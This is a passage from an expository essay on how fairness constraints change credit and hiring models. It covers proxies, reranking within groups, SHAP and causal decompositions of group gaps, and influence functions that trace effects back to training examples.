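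Few employers record hair length, but the admissions data discussed in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) contained an equivalent proxy for gender, the applicant's subfield. The constrained model favoured fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised fields with more men, such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women applying in machine learning, where the department most lacked women. Fazelpour and Lipton add that such a rule gives women a reason to apply only where they are already well represented.

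Subfield is also harder to interpret than hair. An admissions office may have good reasons to consider an applicant's subfield, so the evidence of the constraint's effect is the change in subfield's weight from the baseline model, not its presence in an attribution.

In a neural network, the proxy may be a pattern in the internal layers rather than a named feature. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks on photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling, with a penalty on the gap between groups. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. A stronger penalty was associated with better recovery in 71 of 72 pairs of predicted and protected attributes. When the network predicted attractiveness, the recovery of sex reached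 98%.

So these networks had learned to separate the groups to treat them differently, although the group was not an input. On some tasks, Lohaus and colleagues could closely reproduce a constrained network's decisions by adding a multiple of the predicted group to an ordinary prediction. This let them identify people who would have received the favourable decision if their apparent sex or race had been different. Sex is far easier to predict from a face than from a loan application. The researchers also don't expect the result to hold for methods that try to erase group information from the network's internal layers.

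### Order within a group

Unlike group thresholds, group-blind corrections usually reorder people within a group. In the phone example, a member of group B with a probability of 0.6 can rank below another member with a probability of 0.4.

*Reranking individuals* measured such changes in neural networks on five datasets, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Adversarial debiasing, one of the methods tested, trains a model to predict well while making it hard for a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output. On census income data, tau was 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men, so about one pair in ten swapped places. On the COMPAS criminal records, about one pair in thirty did. A pre-processing method that re-encodes the data to hide the protected attribute left the order within each sex on the income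 data essentially random. The researchers used default settings, and some reordering may be ordinary variation between models of similar accuracy, so I would not treat these figures as typical of careful use.

Whether reordering is a fault depends on the kind of bias in the data. Suppose that employers paid all women 10% less than equally educated men. The order among women would still be right, and a lower threshold for women would correct the bias completely. Now suppose that employers penalised mothers but treated other women fairly. The order among women would then be wrong, and a good correction should change it. *Reranking individuals* proves that, in general, the fair decisions amount to a threshold on the biased score in each group exactly when bias has left the order within each group intact.

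*"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (Favier and Calders, 2024) shows that a set of common assumptions about bias implies that bias leaves the ranking of people within each group intact. A developer who accepts those assumptions but deploys a model that reorders people within groups is being inconsistent. A developer who rejects them still needs evidence that the new order is better. For example, a model that uses hair length as a proxy for gender can move long-haired women above short-haired women, which doesn't correct any past injustice among women.

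### The case for staying blind, and its cost

There are serious reasons to accept these side effects. US law forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and the Supreme Court has barred the use of race in college admissions. A lender may lack data on the attribute because privacy rules can restrict its collection. Blindness also guarantees that two applicants who submit identical information face the same rule, which many people value. In such settings, *Reranking individuals* accepts that pre-processing or in-processing may be the better choice, even at a worse trade-off.

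Lipton and colleagues reply that this guarantee can have little value. If the other features reveal the group completely, a group-blind model can reproduce any pair of group thresholds, and they see no reason to consider it less suspect than a model that uses the group openly. They also point out that developers have a bad incentive to add features that predict the group but have no bearing on the outcome, because these can improve a constrained model. In the worked example, adding the phone brand cut the accuracy loss from 8.75 points to 3.5.

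Hou and Zhang examined how large the multiplier can become when the constraint is equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. If the decision-maker knows the group, the multiplier stays below 1 however small the permitted gap. If the decision-maker doesn't know the group, the only general limit is 1 divided by the permitted gap, which is 100 for a gap of one percentage point. For any permitted gap, some populations have a multiplier within a constant factor of that limit. These are worst cases, and many populations will have much smaller multipliers. The multiplier gets this large when the features barely distinguish the groups, because each changed decision then narrows the gap only slightly.

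A large multiplier also increases the effect of errors in estimating each applicant's group. With two equal groups under demographic parity, overestimating the probability that someone belongs to group A by 0.1 raises that person's threshold by 0.2 times the multiplier. With the phone example's multiplier of 0.28, the threshold rises by about 0.06, which matters only in borderline cases. With a multiplier of 5, it rises by a full point, and the estimation error alone could decide the application.

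## Dividing the effect among features and causal pathways

Robin's lender narrowed the gap between men and women by giving less weight to job tenure. The model has only three features, so comparing the weights is enough to show this. For a larger model, a developer can calculate how much each feature contributes to the gap before and after the constraint is applied. A related calculation divides the gap among the causal pathways from the protected attribute to the decision, but it depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the lender's records.

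### Each feature's share of the gap

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its n players. Write v(S) for what a set of players S would earn without the others. The share of player i is the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of players in S. The bracket is the amount that i adds by joining S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

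In SHAP, the players are features, and v(S) is the model's expected output for a person when it has only the features in S. Begley and colleagues change v by multiplying the output for each member of group A by 1/p_A and the output for each member of group B by −1/p_B, where p_A and p_B are again the groups' shares of all applicants. The average of these weighted outputs is the average output in group A minus the average output in group B. So v(S) becomes the gap that remains if every applicant keeps their own values for the features in S and takes the rest from a randomly chosen applicant. This gap is zero when no features are kept and equals the model's full gap when all are kept, so the features' shares add up to the full gap.

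Suppose a model uses only tenure and income and has a gap of 20 points. The gap is 12 points if applicants keep only their own tenure, and 4 points if they keep only their own income. Tenure therefore adds 12 points when it is added first and 16 when it is added second, so its share is the average, 14 points. Income's share is the other 6.

A developer who already has SHAP values can find each feature's share by averaging its SHAP values within each group and subtracting one average from the other. The existing values are enough because the weight on a person's output multiplies all of that person's SHAP values equally. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, uses this method. For a simple points system, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature.

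The same method works for equalized odds if the developer calculates the shares separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted.

Begley and colleagues apply the method to predicted probabilities, so the shares add up to the gap in average probability, which can differ from the gap in approvals at a fixed threshold. To explain approvals, a lender can use the decision as the output, with 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. The shares also depend on where the missing values come from. Taking them from random applicants can create impossible people, such as a woman whose recorded family relationship is "husband". Begley and colleagues note that it would be more natural to draw them from applicants who match on the features already kept.

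### The baseline, the correction and the result

The shares are most useful for explaining a constraint when the constrained model is the baseline plus a learned correction, because the shares for the baseline and the correction add up to the shares for the constrained model.

Suppose that half the applicants to Robin's lender are men and that the groups have the averages in the first column. The correction subtracts 1.2 points for each year of tenure above the average and adds 1.2 for each year below it.

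| Feature (average for men, for women) | Baseline | Correction | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job tenure (7 years, 5 years) | +4.0 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| Income (£42,000, £38,000) | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Missed payments (1.1, 0.9) | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Men's average score minus women's | 5.0 | −2.4 | 2.6 |

The middle column contains the explanation of the constraint, and the lender could give that explanation to an auditor in one sentence. If the lender had adjusted the score by sex instead, the column's only entry would be for sex.

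In a real model, the correction can be a neural network. Begley and colleagues freeze the baseline and train only the correction, using an existing fairness method. They add the correction to the baseline's log-odds, which keeps the final probability between 0 and 1. They define the correction's effect as the resulting change in probability. The developer chooses the correction's inputs. If it receives only the baseline's output and the person's group, it is a form of post-processing. If it receives the features but not the group, the correction itself is group-blind. The baseline can be any model that returns predictions, including one the developer can only query over a network.

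Begley and colleagues tried this on census records of about 45,000 Americans, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained the correction by adversarial debiasing and drew separate sets of charts for accuracy and for the gap between the sexes.

In the baseline, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and a great deal to the gap. The correction reduced the accuracy that came from sex, marital status and family relationship, and changes in these three features' contributions accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still widened the gap, but sex and family relationship narrowed it by almost the same amount.

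The corrected model reached near-parity by offsetting one disparity with another, and it still used marital status. Someone who saw only the final gap could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped relying on features that favour men. Two influences that cancel on average also need not cancel for each person. The SHAP tutorial shows this with simulated loan data in which the records understate women's job histories and miss some of their defaults. These errors push women's average scores in opposite directions, so the overall gap between the sexes is close to zero. But the model learns the effect of the missing defaults from purchases of a brand that women buy more often, so a woman who doesn't buy it gets a lower score than she should.

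The total is harder to manipulate than any one feature's share. A developer can train a model to hide its direct use of sex, but sex's share then moves to its proxies, and the shares still add up to the gap.

### Accuracy at each permitted gap

A correction that is easy to explain would be less attractive if it reduced accuracy much more than retraining the whole model. Begley and colleagues compared the two approaches, both using adversarial debiasing, on the income data and the COMPAS criminal records. The table gives accuracy in percent.

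| Largest permitted gap | Income, retrained | Income, correction | COMPAS, retrained | COMPAS, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.65 | 84.74 | 75.19 | 74.24 |
| 0.08 | 84.18 | 84.48 | 75.19 | 74.24 |
| 0.06 | 84.06 | 83.78 | 75.19 | 74.24 |
| 0.04 | 83.58 | 83.61 | 74.62 | 73.30 |
| 0.02 | 83.18 | 83.14 | 74.15 | 73.30 |
| 0.01 | 83.15 | 82.99 | 74.15 | 73.20 |
| 0.005 | 83.15 | 82.96 | 74.15 | 72.73 |

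On the income data, the correction is about as accurate as retraining. On COMPAS it is about one percentage point less accurate, but the test set has only about 1,050 people, so one point is ten or eleven people. When Agarwal and colleagues' method replaced adversarial debiasing, the correction on COMPAS was slightly more accurate than retraining under most of the limits. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest test accuracy among the runs that met the limit.

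The correction was also more stable. Under a strict equalized odds limit of 0.01 on the income data, the retrained model's accuracy fell to 75.4%, the same as giving everyone the same prediction. The corrected model kept 83.5% because it started from a baseline that already worked.

### Changes in the ranking of features

Many developers will have only a baseline and a constrained model, with no separate correction to examine. They can compare the importance of each feature in the two models. For example, Anderson and Visweswaran compared feature rankings with and without an equalized odds constraint between Black and non-Black people. The table gives the correlations for all four types of model, including random forest and XGBoost, which each combine many decision trees.

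| | Infections (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The more flexible models generally changed more, and the amount of change sometimes differed between racial groups. For the random forest on the reoffending data, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among the others. A single feature-importance chart for everyone would not show this difference.

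The paper's significance tests are a poor guide to which changes matter. Anderson and Visweswaran mark two rankings as significantly different when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis that they have no correlation. But failing to show that two rankings are related doesn't show that they differ, and with seven or nine features the test has little power. For the random forest on the infection data, the rankings have a correlation of 0.93, the result of two pairs of neighbouring features swapping places among the seven. The paper marks this as a difference at its strictest level. On the bleeding data, which has 210 features, they count a correlation of 0.76 for the neural network among non-Black patients as stable.

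It would be better to compare the change in feature rankings with the variation that ordinary retraining produces. Two features of nearly equal importance can swap ranks when a developer retrains the same model without any constraint. The study compared one baseline with one constrained model in each case, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from this variation.

The largest change in the table is the least informative, because the constrained neural network for infections detected almost none of them. The reported figures are consistent with a test set of 387 children, 138 of whom had infections. The network found 73 of these infections before the constraint and 2 afterwards. A model that almost never predicts an infection has nearly equal error rates in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds even though it is useless. Its accuracy was still 64%, because most of the children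 had no infection. It helps to check what share of real cases each model detects before comparing explanations from before and after a constraint, since SHAP ranks features whether or not the model works.

Rankings also leave out how features interact. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) drew networks in which circles represent features and lines represent interactions. An interaction is the amount by which two features' joint contribution differs from the sum of their separate contributions. The researchers simulated loan applications from two groups, one wealthier and more often employed, and varied the groups' sizes and the degree of prejudice in the approvals.

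Without a constraint, a few features dominated. In the least biased simulation, the applicant's loan history had the most influence and was involved in most of the strong interactions. With a demographic parity constraint, influence spread across more features and more pairs. In the most biased simulation, the constraint weakened the dominant features but left the strongest interaction in place, apparently because the model could not predict well without it.

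If this pattern is general, a fairness constraint makes individual explanations longer, because a refusal that used to have one main reason now has several small ones. Inácio and colleagues say the pattern held in most cases, but the evidence is thin because their networks cover the decision for one randomly chosen applicant in each setting, and the constrained model is itself partly random.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

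A feature's share of the gap doesn't show why the feature differs between groups. In another simulation from the SHAP tutorial, the records understate women's incomes, and reported income receives a large share of the gap in predicted risk. It would receive a similar share if women really earned less, so the attribution alone cannot distinguish the two cases. They call for different remedies, since the lender could correct a reporting error and improve the model at the same time.

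Causal analysis tries to explain the gap in decisions between groups with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), one source of the standard scheme, separates the part of the gap that the protected attribute causes from the part it doesn't, and divides the causal part into direct and indirect effects. A direct effect is the influence of the attribute itself on the decision. An indirect effect runs through other features that the attribute influences, called mediators. The remainder is a spurious effect, which arises because the groups also differ in ways that the attribute didn't cause, through features called confounders.

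In Robin's case, men have two more years of tenure than women on average. Suppose career breaks account for a year and a half of this difference, and the other half-year arises because the men in the records happen to be older. Being a man doesn't make an applicant older, so the half-year is spurious. Suppose also that the differences in income and missed payments are effects of sex. The next table divides the lender's gap by pathway, for the baseline and for two ways of narrowing the gap. In the last column, the threshold rises from 60 to 64 for men and stays at 60 for women, so the column shows scores relative to the threshold.

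| Men's average minus women's (points) | Baseline | Less credit for tenure | Higher threshold for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Indirect | 4 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Spurious | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2.6 | 1 |

The higher threshold leaves the existing pathways unchanged and adds a direct effect that works against them. Reducing the credit for tenure weakens both existing pathways, because the model can't distinguish a year lost to a career break from a year that a younger applicant hasn't had time to work. If the lender thinks only the career breaks are unfair, neither method corrects for them alone. Demographic parity limits only the total effect, so it allows any combination of changes that brings the total down.

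The effects add up neatly here because the model is a weighted sum. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derived a formula that works for models of any form. It moves from women's approval rate to men's in steps:

1. Start with women's actual approval rate.
2. Reweight the women so that their ages match the men's. The change is the spurious effect.
3. Reweight them again so that tenure, income and missed payments also match the men's at each age. The change is the indirect effect.
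4. Move to men's actual approval rate. The change is the direct effect.

The steps always add up to the full gap, and a lender can calculate each one from its records if they contain all the relevant features. However, starting from the men can change the sizes of the three effects, because the value of an extra year of tenure may depend on age or sex.

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious effect with a hypothetical company that hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. In their extreme version, the company hires every non-believer and no believers. The whole gap is spurious because religion has no influence on hiring. Measures that capture only the effects of religion detect nothing, so they would not help a court explain the complete disparity.

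The formula can also predict how much of the gap would remain if a pathway were removed. In one simulation with a gap of 35.2 points, removing the direct effect left 27.7 points, removing the indirect effect left 30.6, and removing the spurious effect left 12.1. These predictions assume that everything else stays the same, but retraining a model under a constraint may change its other pathways as the training recovers accuracy.

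The effects of different pathways can cancel, just as those of features can. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the total gap was under one percentage point, while the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points, in opposite directions. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a milder example, in which the direct effect lowers women's chance of a favourable decision by one sixth and a spurious effect raises it by one sixth. In either case, a lender that reported only the small total would be accurate but would leave out the direct discrimination.

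Some constraints create an offset on purpose, as the higher threshold for men does. American courts have required affirmative action to be "narrowly tailored", and Zhang and Bareinboim propose a mathematical version of this requirement, in which the deliberate direct effect should be no larger than the disparity that the other pathways leave. In the table, an offset of four points against a disparity of five would qualify, but an offset of seven would not, because it would put women ahead. This is their interpretation, and a court would not necessarily apply it.

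### The accuracy lost along each pathway

A lender may be willing to remove a pathway only if the loss of accuracy is small. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure that loss by training a model for every combination of pathways that the developer might remove. In each model, the effects along the removed pathways must be zero. The effects along the other pathways must match those in the real outcomes, so the model can't make up for a removed pathway by exaggerating the effect along a permitted one.

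The loss depends on the order of removal. A small numerical version of the paper's opening example shows why. Half the employees are men, and being a man adds 2 units to salary directly and another 2 through experience. Among employees of the same sex, experience has a variance of 1. The predictions are weighted sums of sex and experience with no constant term.

| Order of removal | Added error from removing the direct effect | Added error from removing the indirect effect | Total |
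|---|---|---|---|
| Direct first | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Indirect first | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual salary. Whichever effect is removed first seems to add little error, because the other still captures part of the difference between men and women. Removing the last one leaves the model with no way to capture that difference. Averaging each effect's added error over the possible removal orders gives its pathway's Shapley value, with pathways in place of features. Including spurious effects brings the number of orders to six.

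Dividing the reduction in the gap by the added error gives a ratio for each pathway. This ratio resembles the reciprocal of the multiplier from the threshold calculation, but it applies to removing a whole pathway rather than reducing the gap slightly further.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to the 2018 salaries of US government employees, with age, race and nationality as confounders and marital status, education and job information as mediators. Removing the indirect effect of sex added the most error. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap most per unit of added error, so an employer could narrow the gap substantially with little added error by removing that effect alone.

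On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, the direct effect was negligible. Accuracy here is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who doesn't. Removing the indirect effect, which runs through charges and criminal history, lowered AUROC by about 12% and the gap by 5%. Removing the spurious effect, which runs through age and sex, lowered AUROC by 6% and the gap by 3%. For each 1% of AUROC lost, the gap therefore fell by 0.42% when the indirect effect was removed and by 0.50% when the spurious effect was removed, a difference small enough that another sample might reverse it.

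These figures can help people decide which pathways to remove, but they don't show which ones are unfair. Removing the effect of past convictions from a risk score lowers accuracy by the same amount whether a court accepts that effect or objects that the convictions reflect racial differences in policing.

### Removing the direct effect without creating a proxy

Deleting the protected attribute and retraining removes its direct effect, but can give its proxies more influence than they had before. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) calls this increase induced discrimination and offers a simple way to avoid it.

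Suppose loan officers set interest rates using only race and salary, and charge an average applicant 9% if the applicant is White and 11% if not. The two groups are the same size and have the same distribution of salaries. Four fifths of White applicants live in wealthy neighbourhoods, compared with one fifth of the others, but the officers have never considered neighbourhood.

A model trained on these decisions without race would learn to use neighbourhood. An applicant with an average salary would pay 9.4% in a wealthy neighbourhood and 10.6% elsewhere. White applicants would pay 0.72 percentage points less on average than other applicants, and residents of poorer neighbourhoods would face a penalty that did not exist in the original decisions.

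Grabowicz and colleagues train the model with race included, so it learns that race, not neighbourhood, affects the outcome. To make a decision, they run the model for each possible race and average the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. Everyone with an average salary pays 10%, and neighbourhood still has no effect. The lender needs data on race to train the model, but not to decide on an application.

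Other causal methods calculate what a person would have received as a member of one reference group. Treating everyone as White would give 9% here, and treating everyone as non-White would give 11%. Grabowicz and colleagues object that the choice of reference group is arbitrary and show that, for linear models, averaging is at least as accurate as using any one group.

Their definition can also help explain a constraint's effect, by measuring each remaining feature's influence before and after the constraint is applied and looking for changes in features that correlate with the protected attribute. They applied this to several existing fairness methods. In one synthetic dataset, two features correlated with the protected attribute, but only one affected the outcome. As the irrelevant feature's correlation with the protected attribute rose, the constrained models gave that feature more influence.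 They used it to offset the disparity, which let them rely more on the predictive feature. Hair length played the same role in Lipton and colleagues' hiring example.

The averaging method does not aim for demographic parity and usually doesn't achieve it. On COMPAS, German credit and census income data, most of the existing methods came closer to parity. They did so by using the protected attribute directly or by changing the influence of correlated features, and they were often less accurate. Grabowicz and colleagues had exaggerated the racial bias in COMPAS by deleting 500 records of African-Americans who did not reoffend, so the sizes of the differences on that dataset are weak evidence about the original data.

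Averaging is enough only if the other features are fair. If employers have underpaid non-White workers, salary carries that discrimination into the interest rate. Grabowicz and colleagues propose correcting salary first, by the same method, and then using the corrected figure in the loan model. They acknowledge that a lender could skip this step and still meet their definition for the loan model alone.

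They have a related objection to methods that declare certain pathways fair. If the law permits lenders to consider neighbourhood, and nothing limits how much influence may pass through it, a model can discriminate by race through neighbourhood to any degree. Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement that permitted effects keep their original size partly answers this objection. It prevents the model from increasing the overall effect of neighbourhood, but it allows whatever effect is already present in the past outcomes.

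### When the causal diagram is wrong

Dividing a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects requires a known causal diagram. The developer has to classify every feature as a confounder or a mediator, and no unrecorded factor may influence more than one of the variables. Grabowicz and colleagues make no assumption about how the features relate to the protected attribute, but they still assume that the features and the attribute act directly on the decision and that no unmeasured factor confounds the result.

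Classifying a variable as a confounder or a mediator can be contentious. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, which means that the protected attribute doesn't influence it. That is plausible for sex but doubtful for race, because housing discrimination has affected where people live. If race does influence postcode, then postcode is a mediator, and part of the effect classified as spurious is an indirect effect of race. A lender that had decided to remove only the effects of race would leave this part in place and explain the remaining disparity as a coincidence.

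Unrecorded factors can make a direct effect appear where none exists. Suppose past loan officers ignored sex but considered applicants' savings, which nobody recorded. If men had more savings than women of the same age, income and tenure, the analysis would attribute the resulting difference in approvals to sex itself.

Reversed arrows in a causal graph cause a different error. Grabowicz and colleagues warn about features that are consequences of the outcome. For example, people in financial difficulty may contact a debt adviser, and women may do so more readily than men. Among those who have contacted one, men are then more likely to be in serious difficulty. A model that receives both features would give weight to sex even if men and women were equally likely to default.

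A lender can analyse its own model with more certainty than past human decisions because it knows every input to the model. If sex is not an input, its direct effect on the score is zero, whatever the causal diagram. The split between indirect and spurious effects is still uncertain because it depends on how applicants came to have their tenure and income.

The available data may limit an effect to a range even when they can't determine it exactly. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds such ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects. The range can be too wide to show the direction of the effect. If an indirect effect lies between −1 and 5 points, for example, the lender can't tell which sex that pathway favours.

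## Tracing the effect to training examples

A model learns its feature weights from past cases, so a developer can also ask which of those cases led the lender to refuse Robin under the constraint. Developers usually use influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would have changed if one case had been missing from the training data. The estimates are good for simple models but often poor for deep neural networks.

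### Leaving out one loan

The direct method is to delete a past loan, retrain the model and compare Robin's score before and after. That takes one retraining for every loan. An influence function estimates the same change from the finished model:

change in the model's parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of past loans. The gradient, g, measures how much the model's error on the deleted loan changes with a small increase in each parameter. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the error across all the loans rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so deleting one of many similar loans has little effect. Multiplying the result by the sensitivity of Robin's score to each parameter gives the change in that score.

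The simplest model predicts the average repayment rate for every applicant. If 80 of 100 past borrowers repaid, it predicts 80%. The formula estimates that deleting one repaid loan would lower the prediction by 0.2 points, and retraining gives 79/99, also a drop of 0.2 points. The formula is less accurate for groups of loans. If 50 repaid loans are deleted, the individual estimates add up to a drop of 10 points, but retraining gives 30/50, a drop of 20 points.

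### Separating the loss from the constraint

Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, extended the idea to models trained with a fairness penalty. They replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation:

1. Training moves the parameters in small steps, and every past loan contributes to each step.
2. To imitate leaving out loan i, undo its contribution to one step.
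3. Multiply the change in each parameter by the sensitivity of applicant j's score to that parameter, and add up the results.

The training objective is the prediction loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ acts as a multiplier. If the penalty is a sum with one term per loan, each loan contributes only its own term, and the result has two parts:

change in j's score ≈ (η/n) × Θ(i, j) × (loss slope + λ × penalty slope)

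The step size is η, and the slopes are how fast loan i's loss and penalty change as its score rises. Θ(i, j) is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two cases. To calculate it, the developer multiplies the two scores' sensitivities to each parameter and adds up the products over all parameters. The similarity is high when the same parameters determine both scores, because any adjustment for loan i then changes j's score too.

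Wang and colleagues replace the gap in approval rates with a smooth substitute, a relaxed version of demographic parity. In the lender's case, the penalty is the men's total score minus the women's, all divided by n. While the men's total is higher, the penalty slope is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman. The constraint makes a man's record lower the scores of similar applicants of either sex and a woman's record raise them, whether or not the borrower repaid.

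Suppose the lender's model uses only job tenure and returns the log-odds of repayment. If we measure tenure as the difference from the six-year average, the similarity between two people is 1 plus the product of their tenures. Robin has eleven years, or +5, and a borrower with ten years has +4, so their similarity is 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. The table shows how four past loans affect Robin's score when λ is 0.5, leaving out the factor η/n. All four borrowers repaid. The model gives an 80% chance of repayment after ten years in a job and 60% after three.

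| Past borrower | Similarity to Robin | Effect through the loss | Effect through the constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, ten years | 21 | +4.2 | −10.5 | −6.3 |
| Woman, ten years | 21 | +4.2 | +10.5 | +14.7 |
| Man, three years | −14 | −5.6 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Woman, three years | −14 | −5.6 | −7.0 | −12.6 |

The man in the first row resembles Robin and repaid his loan, yet his record lowers Robin's score. His repayment is evidence that long-serving employees repay, so the record raises Robin's score through the loss. But it also adds another high score for a man, which increases the constraint's penalty. Training reduces that penalty by giving less credit for tenure, and this lowers Robin's score by more than the loss raises it.

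In the lender's records, men average seven years of tenure and women average five. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall average is six years, and the constraint's average effect on Robin is −2.5, or −0.5 for each year above that average. An applicant with one year in the job would gain 2.5. The effects of individual loans therefore combine into the same reduced credit for tenure that comparing feature weights would show.

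However, they do not add up to the points Robin lost. The formula describes the constrained model, where the total effects through the loss and through the constraint cancel out once training has finished. The first part also differs from a loan's influence in the baseline model, because the baseline makes different errors.

For equalized odds, the same +1 and −1 apply separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted. If one group is ahead on both error rates, Wang and colleagues show that the influences are identical to those for demographic parity. They match because the relaxed penalties ignore group sizes, even though the exact constraints lead to different thresholds. An auditor therefore could not use these influences to work out which constraint the lender had imposed.

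The formula covers in-processing. Pre-processing methods that reweight past loans multiply each loan's influence by its new weight. Massaging changes the labels of some loans, which reverses the direction of their effect through the loss. Post-processing does not change the training objective, so every loan has the same influence on Robin's score as before, even though the higher threshold turns the approval into a refusal. Tracing that refusal to past loans would require working out how each loan affected the choice of threshold.

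### Training on fewer examples

To test whether the scores identify examples that matter for fairness, Wang and colleagues calculated each example's average effect on the penalty. They deleted the examples with the smallest effects, in either direction, and trained a model on the rest with the relaxed demographic parity penalty. They compared this with deleting examples at random and with deleting them based on their influence on the loss.

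| Data | Prediction and protected attribute | Result of pruning by influence on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | High income; sex | Accuracy matched pruning by loss with more than 20% of the data; the gap was much smaller with less than 40% |
| Photographs of celebrities | Smiling; sex | Accuracy followed a similar trend above 20% and fell sharply below it; the gap shrank as data were removed |
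| Online comments | Toxicity; race | The gap shrank, but predictions became uninformative below 20% |

On the census data, keeping 20–40% of the examples gave the best compromise. When less than 10% remained, the gap became large again, perhaps because there was too little information left. On the comments, the gain in fairness came with much lower accuracy than pruning by loss.

These results suggest that the scores contain information about fairness. They don't show that an individual score predicts the effect of removing one example, because the experiments removed most of the data at once. Wang and colleagues also checked the formula on 1,000 pairs of training and test cases and found a correlation close to 1 between its predictions and the actual effect of a single training update. They didn't compare the predictions with the results of retraining, and the effect of leaving a loan out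 of the whole training process could be quite different.

### Finding the groups behind a bias

A list of thousands of influential loans is hard to use. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, introduced Gopher, a system that looks for groups of training examples with a short description. It measures a group's responsibility for a bias as

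(bias of the original model − bias after removing the group) / bias of the original model

A responsibility of 0.4 means that retraining without the group would reduce the bias by 40%. Gopher starts with one-condition descriptions, such as "female", and combines them into longer ones. It discards groups below a minimum size, which was 5% of the data in the main experiments. It keeps a longer description only if its responsibility is higher than that of each description it combines. Finally, it ranks the groups by responsibility divided by size and skips any that overlap too much with a group already listed.

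Pradhan and colleagues applied Gopher to data on 1,000 German bank customers, using a logistic regression model that favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the data, and removing them reduced the bias by 55.2%. Men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their credit made up 6.25%, and removing them reduced the bias by 35.8%. Removing a third group reduced it by 14.8%. These reductions add up to 105.8%, so unlike Shapley values, they are not shares of a total.

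They also don't show that the records are wrong. Most of the older customers in these groups were labeled good risks, and those labels may be accurate. The census data are more clearly faulty. They give household income for married people, and more of the married people are men, so men appear to earn more. Gopher's preference for small groups can hide a widespread cause like this one. Removing everyone who was married eliminated almost all of the bias, but this group contained about 47% of the data, so it ranked too low to appear among the top explanations.

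Gopher can also propose changes to a group's records. Changing the older German women's records to describe men under 45 reduced the bias by 42.0%, somewhat less than deleting the records did. Such an edit tests what the model learned from the records, and a lender should not treat it as a correction.

Gopher's formula is for explaining bias in a single model, so a lender would use it on the baseline to find the records whose effects the constraint has to offset. It works badly on a model that already satisfies the constraint, because it divides by the remaining bias. That bias is close to zero, so a trivial change can look enormous.

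Gopher does not cover random forests because it needs a loss with a well-defined gradient and Hessian. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) applies similar definitions to random forests. It uses machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

### Changing labels instead of deleting examples

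Past labels may reflect prejudice, so changing a label can be more informative than deleting the example. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few labels that, if changed, would reverse one person's result. They rank past cases using a linear approximation of training and how closely the neurons each case activates match those activated by the person's case. They then flip the labels of the top-ranked cases and retrain the model to see whether the decision changes.

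For 38 of 182 people in the German credit data, an exhaustive search found a single training label that would reverse the prediction if flipped, and the ranking method identified all 38 cases. On four larger datasets, flipping at most 0.1% of the labels reversed between 9% and 22% of the predictions tested. These are minimum figures, because an exhaustive search was impossible. A lender that used massaging could use the same approach to check whether a handful of relabelled loans had caused an applicant to be rejected.

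Influence functions can help find wrong labels, which matters because most fairness constraints treat the labels as correct. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used images of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They looked for training images that increased the error on misclassified test images. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, false labels also tended to have higher influence scores. But the researchers randomly chose which labels to change, and labels that reflect prejudice may follow a pattern that the model learns as if it were correct.

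### How accurate the estimates are

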